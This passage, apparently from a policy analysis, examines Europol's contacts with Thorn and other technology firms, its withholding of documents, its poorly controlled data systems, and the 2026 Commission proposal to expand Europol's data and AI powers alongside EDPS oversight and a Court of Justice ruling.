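Thorn is a US nonprofit that sells software for detecting child abuse images. Since 2022 it has also campaigned for an EU law, proposed by the Commission that May, that would require messaging services to search for such images. The journalists obtained emails between Thorn and Europol through access requests. In April 2022 a Europol official asked whether staff working on child sexual exploitation could access a Thorn resource, whose purpose Europol has redacted. Thorn sent a confidential document in reply. Five months later Europol asked for help obtaining classifiers to evaluate from a project in which Thorn had taken part. Thorn later presented its own classifier at Europol's headquarters, and the two were still discussing the product in May 2025.

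Nuno Moniz, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Notre Dame, told the journalists that Europol was treating Thorn as a partner "with privileged access". Europol replied that it had bought no such software from Thorn and that "not a single AI model from Thorn has been considered for use". This reply can be consistent with the emails, although they seem to conflict. The classifiers Europol wanted to evaluate came from a joint project and may not have been Thorn's, and listening to a presentation does not amount to considering a purchase. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Union Agency for Law Enforcement Cooperation (Europol)* (2025) describes the exchanges as "very short emails", although two that Europol still withholds refer to its consideration of specific tools.

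The emails therefore prove regular contact and an exchange of technical information, but not that Thorn changed what Europol built or bought. The evidence that Thorn influenced the Commission is stronger. Euronews (2024) reported the Ombudsman's conclusion that Thorn's input had "significantly informed" the Commission's decisions on the proposed law.

Europol also tried to influence the Commission. At a 2022 meeting with a senior home affairs official, it argued that "all data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement" and that training algorithms required good data. It suggested that the technology for finding child abuse material could search for other content, and it asked for police to be free to use AI in investigations despite the coming AI Act. Europol later told the Ombudsman that it had only provided technical expertise on the child abuse proposal and had not aimed to influence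 the text. The Ombudsman, whose staff had inspected the documents, found that the exchanges were meant to feed into the proposal.

In February 2025, the Ombudsman found maladministration in how Europol handled the risk of a conflict of interest when one of its officials left for Thorn. The Ombudsman did not find that Thorn had gained a contract as a result. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, writes that the official had worked on an AI pilot project for detecting abuse images, stayed in the same role for two months before leaving, and later presented a product to former colleagues at a Europol meeting. According to Heise's *Chat control*, Europol approved the move without conditions and kept no record of its assessment. It overlooked an internal recommendation to impose conditions, apparently through human error. Europol has since introduced a specific assessment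 of what departing staff may do in their remaining time at the agency.

### Statewatch on Europol and technology companies

In autumn 2025, Statewatch published a broader report, *Behind closed doors*, by the journalist Giacomo Zandonini and with support from EDRi. It examines the Research and Industry Days, events run by the Innovation Lab at which companies present products to police. This part of the criticism therefore directly concerns the Lab, unlike most of the investigation into Europol's AI tools.

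The first event took place in January 2024. Europol at first withheld most of the companies' names, then released an agenda listing 19 participants. Statewatch found that the agenda omitted at least two more companies. The companies offered tools for monitoring the dark web, analysing social networks and identifying speakers from a few seconds of audio. At least 32 companies and research projects attended in February 2025, and this time Europol published the list. It included Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose equipment extracts data from locked phones, and Paliscope, a Swedish company that has built the face search engine PimEyes into its software.

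A company's place on the programme is weak evidence that it influenced Europol. NEC attended in January 2024, but if the EDPS was right that Europol had already bought NeoFace Watch, the event cannot explain the purchase. Zandonini is more persuasive on secrecy. Under the call for the February 2026 event, companies could keep their names off public documents and decline to share their presentations. EU law says Europol should consult a company when someone requests that company's documents, but Zandonini argues that Europol cannot promise in advance to let the company decide whether to release them.

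Other contacts in the report have little to do with the Lab. Palantir, a US data analysis company, supplied software for Europol's analysis system until 2021, and Europol released only two of 69 documents about their dealings. Clearview AI, which built a face database from pictures scraped from the internet, demonstrated its product at Europol in 2020. The EDPS then advised Europol not to use it. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its staff would work inside Europol's cybercrime centre to support joint operations. Zandonini also found a second official who left for the company Maltego Technologies and soon returned to present and train at Europol events. Europol would not discuss the case, citing data protection, and no authority has found that it broke the rules.

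### What Europol withholds, and why

The journalists asked for the impact assessments, the "model cards" that describe how Europol developed its algorithms, and minutes of Management Board meetings. Europol refused to release key documents and heavily redacted others. It told Computer Weekly that documents it shares with the EDPS for oversight should not become public under the Europol Regulation, and that details in an impact assessment could help criminals. When Statewatch asked about particular companies, Europol replied that naming its tools or licences would endanger its operations and breach its agreements with suppliers.

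Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a criminal who knows which phones Europol can unlock will choose a different one. But that does not justify withholding everything about how Europol tests for bias or corrects errors. The EDPS's opinions on EU-CARES and NeoFace Watch are now public with their technical details redacted, and they still show what the risks were and what the EDPS demanded.

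In November 2025 the journalists had five complaints pending with the European Ombudsman. On 28 November the Ombudsman closed two cases about Europol's exchanges with Thorn and the Commission. By then Europol had released parts of five Thorn emails it had previously withheld completely, and all or part of three documents from its exchanges with the Commission. The Ombudsman accepted that public security could justify some of the remaining redactions. She was not convinced by Europol's arguments about commercial interests and confidential decision-making, and regretted that its reasons had barely changed since its first refusals. The decisions came more than a year after the first complaint and did not cover the impact assessments or model cards.

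According to the European Ombudsman, in September 2025 Europol gave wide access to the text of a deputy executive director's speech but withheld a part about organisational proposals. The person who had requested the speech asked Europol to reconsider.

### Parliamentarians and the Fundamental Rights Officer

Europol told the Ombudsman that parliamentary scrutiny already largely ensured its legitimacy and accountability. But when the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group asked for a detailed report on the AI programme, Europol sent four pages describing its internal vetting in general terms, with nothing substantial about the systems. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the group, told the journalists that it remained "very complex" for members to assess the risks. The group did learn about NeoFace Watch from the EDPS in February 2024, but Europol cannot reasonably rely on the group as a substitute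 for public disclosure while giving it so little to examine.

Bárbara Simão of Article 19, a human rights organisation in London, reviewed several of the Fundamental Rights Officer's opinions on AI tools for the investigation. She called the role "institutionally weak" and said it must move beyond "a symbolic function". Lawmakers gave the officer no binding powers, but the opinions themselves also have weaknesses. In several, the officer admitted that "no tools exist for the fundamental rights assessment of tools using artificial intelligence", and instead took inspiration from ethics guidelines, including a textbook from 1998. A two-page opinion on the planned abuse-image classifier included four lines on bias, in which the officer recommended a balanced mix of ages, genders and races in the training data. The advice was sensible, but it did not explain how Europol should check whether the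 finished tool worked equally well for everyone.

Jürgen Ebner, Europol's deputy executive director, argued in POLITICO in November 2025 that legal checks delay police while criminals use AI freely. Europol told Computer Weekly that consulting the EDPS takes "significant time and resources", and that experts check any AI output before analysts use it.

Delay can do real harm, since under the old system for child abuse reports an urgent case could wait days before Europol collected it. But the EDPS accounted for only part of the time it took to introduce EU-CARES and NeoFace Watch. It gave its opinion on EU-CARES 11 weeks after Europol's request, and Europol launched the system about six months later. The opinion on NeoFace Watch took nine weeks. The full burden was greater, because Europol also needed time to prepare its assessments and carry out the changes. For EU-CARES, though, some of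 that time went on safeguards that Europol had left out of its original plan, to avoid wrongly linking people to child abuse.

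## 2026: hidden data systems and the proposal to expand Europol

On 5 May 2026 Solomon and Computer Weekly published a second investigation into Europol, this time with the German newsroom Correctiv. Correctiv's *They protect the law while breaking it* is about the computer systems in which Europol's analysts store and search data. The reporters used leaked emails, documents obtained through access requests, and interviews with former officials, who spoke anonymously. Seven weeks later the European Commission proposed a law that would give Europol more data and a larger role in developing AI.

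### The Computer Forensic Network and "Pressure Cooker"

Europol set up its Computer Forensic Network in 2012 to filter digital material and link it to particular investigations. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, national forces sent it large volumes of phone records, police reports and travel data. Former officials say that Europol's cybercrime centre then took control of the network, which the IT department was supposed to help manage. By 2019 the network held at least 2,000 terabytes, almost 420 times as much as Europol's official criminal databases.

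That year Europol's data protection officer, Daniel Drewer, warned the three deputy directors that 99% of the agency's operational data was in the network, without basic data protection and security safeguards. An internal task force found poor control of privileged accounts, no password management and inadequate logs. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, told the EDPS about Drewer's findings on 1 April 2019, starting the dispute that led to the 2022 deletion order.

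In public, that dispute was about how long Europol could keep data. The documents show that Europol also could not reliably tell who had opened or changed the data. In late 2023 the EDPS found that this could still sometimes only be inferred from the logs. In February 2026 the EDPS told the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group that it would stop monitoring the network, although Europol had not carried out 15 of its 150 recommendations, including some on core security safeguards.

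Europol replied that it had disclosed the network itself, that only authorised staff had access, and that a 2012 policy covered access and logging. The reply does not contradict Drewer's note, because staff may not have followed the policy. The allegations about the network are well supported, mostly by Europol's own documents.

There is less evidence about the tool staff called "Pressure Cooker". In 2019 an IT employee wrote that an operational unit was managing it "in its entirety". In October 2022 another employee warned senior officials that the EDPS might soon learn of the "irregular situation". Former officials describe a space where analysts could store and analyse data without the constraints of EU law. Europol says that the name simply referred to its Internet Facing Operational Environment, that this system complies with the law, and that it hid nothing from the EDPS.

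The EDPS says it learned the name from Europol's IT work plan for 2022, which described a proposed interim system. Europol therefore did not conceal the name, but the 2019 email refers to something already running. The emails are good evidence that IT staff thought the tool lacked proper controls. The claims that Europol deliberately hid it for years, and may still be using it, depend mainly on the anonymous officials. One of them says Europol tried to formalise the tool in 2025, when it consulted the EDPS on a supposedly new "Quick Response Area". The EDPS warned that this could become a "full-fledged parallel environment" and told the reporters it saw a risk of "fishing expeditions" for data unrelated to any investigation. Europol called that a misrepresentation.

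Front-LEX, an organisation that brings strategic legal cases, has filed a complaint to make the EDPS ban such systems. The complaint was still open in September, according to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026). Oren's *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (2026) reported on 6 November that the EDPS was investigating how Europol handles sensitive personal information, which may be a new inquiry.

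Both systems belonged to Europol's operational side. The reporters found no link to the Innovation Lab or the Hub, and did not show that anyone had run AI on the systems. The findings still matter for AI because Europol trains its models on operational data or uses them to search it. If Europol cannot tell who has altered a file, it cannot be sure what a model has learned from it. Critics also object that the agency stands to receive much more data while the EDPS's concerns about the data it already holds remain unresolved.

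### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 24 June, would replace the 2016 Europol Regulation entirely. It follows the 2022 reform and a narrower 2025 amendment on migrant smuggling.

National police would have to connect their case management systems to a Europol "cross-checking service" and send it relevant data automatically. The service would compare each new entry with the data it already held and alert the forces concerned to any link. A Europol cloud would host a Police Shared Data Space, where investigators from several countries could work on a case together using Europol's tools, some of which compare biometric data. Non-EU countries with a suitable agreement could join individual cases. The security data space that the Commission announced in 2021 has a similar name but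 was meant for training and testing AI.

The Commission argues that criminal networks operate across borders while each police force sees only part of what they do. Its evaluation of Europol's work from 2017 to 2024 found that member states contribute data unevenly, which leaves gaps in what the agency can detect. The shared space would make it easier to find links between investigations, according to a Commission fact sheet quoted in Computer Weekly's *EU proposes tech backed expansion of Europol policing agency*. The Commission also expects shared systems to save about €42 million compared with separate ones. In April 2025, Europe's police chiefs argued for a more operational Europol.

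The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) includes a standard form on why the EU should act, in which the Commission reports broad agreement among member states and police that Europol needs stronger analysis and technology. The Commission stresses that national authorities would remain responsible for investigations and for any use of force. However, it gives no figures in response to the question of whether anyone has quantified the cross-border problems.

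The proposal would require about €1.053 billion in additional EU funding, a figure also given in the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation*, and would cost member states about €590 million over the first seven years. Campaigners cite €3 billion, which presumably includes money Europol would receive without the reform.

### The Lab, the Hub and AI development

The Commission wants Europol to be "a technology and innovation hub". The phrase refers to the whole agency, not to the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, mention the EU Innovation Hub once, as an example of cooperation that Europol should support.

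The recitals and the Commission's explanatory memorandum describe a new Capabilities and Innovation Service, which would coordinate Europol's research and development, and an advisory group of member states, EU bodies and experts. Neither text mentions the Innovation Lab. The new service and advisory group would probably take over much of what the Lab and the European Clearing Board do now, but the Commission does not explain what would happen to the Lab or the Board.

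The proposed powers over AI are clearer. Europol could develop, host and run AI applications for police across the EU, and several member states together could ask it to build a particular tool. It could also develop ways to decrypt data that police have obtained lawfully. It could test tools in its own secure environments, open these environments to companies in joint research projects, and take part in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes. Before building anything, it would have to check whether a suitable tool already existed.

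The proposal would also weaken the safeguards for research. The current rules require an impact assessment and notice to the EDPS for every project that uses personal data. The new recitals keep the Executive Director's approval but call for the other two steps only when Europol itself considers that a new type of project poses a significant risk. This strengthens EDRi's earlier complaint that Europol judges its own projects, because the agency would also decide which projects needed an assessment.

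The Commission did not study the effects of these changes. Its impact assessment left out "capability and technology development" on the grounds that this already had broad support. That is a poor reason, because broad support does not mean the risks are small. When the EDPS examined Europol's EncroChat models and its later tools, it found risks of bias and error that Europol had not dealt with properly.

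### Whose data Europol could hold

EDRi opposed a larger mandate for Europol in a submission in July 2025. EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026) is a statement by the Protect Not Surveil coalition on the proposal itself, issued in July 2026 with comments from EDRi, the digital rights group Access Now and the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice. Statewatch published its own critique in September.

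The coalition expects the automatic uploads to increase the number of people whose data Europol accesses unlawfully. The uploads would increase the amount of data, but the draft limits whom they can cover. The cross-checking service could hold data only on convicted people, suspects, people whom police have reasonable grounds to believe will commit crimes, and objects linked to crime. The data would have to concern a crime within Europol's remit and be relevant across borders, and police could withhold it on certain grounds. Victims and witnesses would not appear in this service, though Europol could hold data on them in its analysis systems.

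The campaigners' claims about data categorisation are better supported. Under the proposal, Europol would have to distinguish between the legal categories of people only "where applicable and as far as possible". It could also process data on people outside those categories whenever this was relevant and necessary for its work, which is now allowed only as an exception. The Commission itself calls this a "fundamental shift".

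The Commission argues that the same wording already applies to other EU bodies, and that detectives often cannot tell who matters in a large dataset until they have analysed it. Europol would have to delete uncategorised data as soon as it had served its purpose, keep it apart from other data where possible, and inform its data protection officer. Given these conditions, the coalition goes too far in saying Europol could process data "indiscriminately". However, the article on categorisation sets no fixed deadline for deleting such data, whereas Europol now has at most three years to sort a dataset. The Commission says most datasets Europol receives are unstructured. The looser rule could therefore apply to much of what it holds.

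Statewatch says the proposal would let Europol go "fishing for data" on people with no link to an investigation and decide later whether the data was useful. The draft gives Europol up to six months to check whether data is relevant. This alone is not a radical change, since the EDPS accepted in 2022 that Europol must examine a dataset before sorting it. Statewatch's warning applies better to data from the internet, because the recitals would allow Europol to enter people's details into online search engines without this counting as a transfer of personal data to a company. The EDPS's worry about "fishing expeditions" also concerned an internet-facing system.

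The coalition objects that the proposal lowers the threshold for using biometric data to identify people. EU law allows police to do this only when strictly necessary, but one recital of the proposal states that identifying people this way in Europol's main analysis system "should be considered strictly necessary". Europol would then have less need to justify each use, such as a face search with NeoFace Watch, and the EDPS would find it harder to press for limits on such searches.

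### Less time for the EDPS

The coalition warns that Europol could begin sensitive processing without the EDPS's prior approval if the matter was urgent or if the EDPS did not reply within two months. This is broadly correct, although a prior consultation produces advice rather than approval. The EDPS would have eight weeks to reply, with no extensions or pauses. In urgent cases, Europol could start as soon as it had notified the EDPS, in order to counter an immediate criminal threat or protect someone's vital interests. It would have to send the full documents within four weeks of starting.

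The EDPS took more than eight weeks on both EU-CARES and NeoFace Watch. The ban on pausing the deadline could cause more trouble than the eight-week limit. If Europol sent an incomplete notification, as it did for the EncroChat models, the EDPS would lose time waiting for the missing information, and Europol would have less reason to provide it quickly.

Another exemption, which may matter more for AI, would let Europol adjust or deploy an existing tool without consulting the EDPS, as long as the change did not alter the processing in a way that increased the risk to people. This makes sense for routine updates. But Europol resisted consultation over the EncroChat models, and the exemption would give it a legal basis to do so again when, for example, it retrains a model on new data.

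The coalition also says the EDPS would no longer be involved when Europol departs from its normal rules, because oversight would pass to the data protection officer. For uncategorised data, Europol would indeed have to inform the officer but not the EDPS. But the EDPS would still supervise all of Europol's data processing and could ask for its records. Europol would also have to inform it about each operational analysis project. The officer could order the Executive Director to correct a breach and, if that failed, take the matter to the Management Board and finally to the EDPS.

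The coalition describes the officer as lacking independence and powers. Drewer's 2019 note is evidence of independence, since he told his superiors that the EDPS might ban the network most of their work depended on. But De Bolle, not Drewer, informed the EDPS, and the emails about "Pressure Cooker" suggest that staff can warn managers about a problem for years without getting it fixed. An internal officer is a useful addition to outside supervision but a poor replacement for it.

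The Commission says that Europol has used its 2022 powers "without evidence of negative impacts on fundamental rights", and it credits the safeguards. It also complains that data protection procedures slow down Europol's use of new tools, and it proposes to relax some of the same safeguards. The lack of evidence does little to show that rights were respected, because people rarely learn that Europol holds data about them, and for years its largest data store did not properly record who had used it.

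### Companies and research funds

Caterina Rodelli of Access Now accuses the Commission of selling fundamental rights to surveillance companies such as Palantir and cloud providers such as Amazon. The proposal offers little support for naming those two companies. It calls for a "sovereign" cloud and would have Europol consider the risks of depending on suppliers outside the EU, which if anything favours European competitors.

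However, companies in general would gain. Because Europol would have to look for existing products before building its own, it might buy more software. It could also organise joint purchases for several countries and help test commercial products. The recitals call for transparent procedures and objective criteria in those tests, but do not require Europol to publish the results or the companies' names.

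Companies and police forces could also exchange information through Europol's systems, and Europol would receive a copy whenever the exchange concerned a crime within its remit. The draft would require Europol to report to its Management Board, the EU institutions and national parliaments on its dealings with companies.

Statewatch points out that Europol could also take part in research under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The 2022 Regulation let the agency suggest research themes but barred it from bidding for projects. Statewatch puts the programme's budget at €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, but this covers all fields of research, and only a small part could go to police technology. The more serious concern is a conflict of interest, because Europol would help to plan a programme from which it could benefit. The Commission recognises this, and the draft requires both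 the Commission and Europol to ensure that the agency gains no undue advantage, but the recitals do not explain how.

### The EDPS's opinion and the Court's judgment

The EDPS published Opinion 18/2026 on the proposal on 11 August. Eunews' *Europol* (2026) reports that the EDPS warned of greater risks to privacy and called for robust safeguards and real oversight. This supports the campaigners' view of the risks, but the EDPS asked for a safer law, whereas the coalition opposes any expansion of Europol.

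On 17 November the EDPS lost its case at the Court of Justice against the 2022 Regulation's transitional rules on old data (C-698/23 P), according to CDE Universitat de València (2026), a European documentation centre. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, explains that the EDPS, unlike the EU's main institutions, had to show that the law directly affected its own legal position. The Court found that the EDPS had not shown this because it had formally lost none of its powers. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, reports that the judges also noted the EDPS's limited mandate.

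The Court did not decide whether the transitional rules were lawful, or whether Europol's continued use of the data respected fundamental rights. The EDPS can still order Europol to delete data or stop processing it, so Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish campaign site, exaggerates in concluding that the judgment makes the EDPS meaningless. But lawmakers can override such an order with a new law, and the EDPS will usually be unable to challenge that law in court. If the 2026 proposal passes, a challenge would probably have to come from a member state, an EU institution or someone who has found out that Europol holds their data.

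### In Parliament and Council

Parliament and the Council decide on the proposal together, with equal powers. Austrian Parliament records list meetings of the Council's information exchange working party on 22 July and its police working party on 17 and 18 September. They also include an opinion from the Italian Chamber of Deputies on whether the proposal leaves enough to the member states and goes no further than necessary.

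The coalition also objects that the EU treaties give Europol only a supporting role, and only in serious crime. The draft explicitly denies Europol coercive powers, but it would let the agency ask national authorities to consider opening an investigation even when a crime mainly concerned one country, if the crime might affect the EU's internal security. The authorities could still refuse. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a new law, the 2016 Regulation remains in force as amended, including its rules on categorisation and research.
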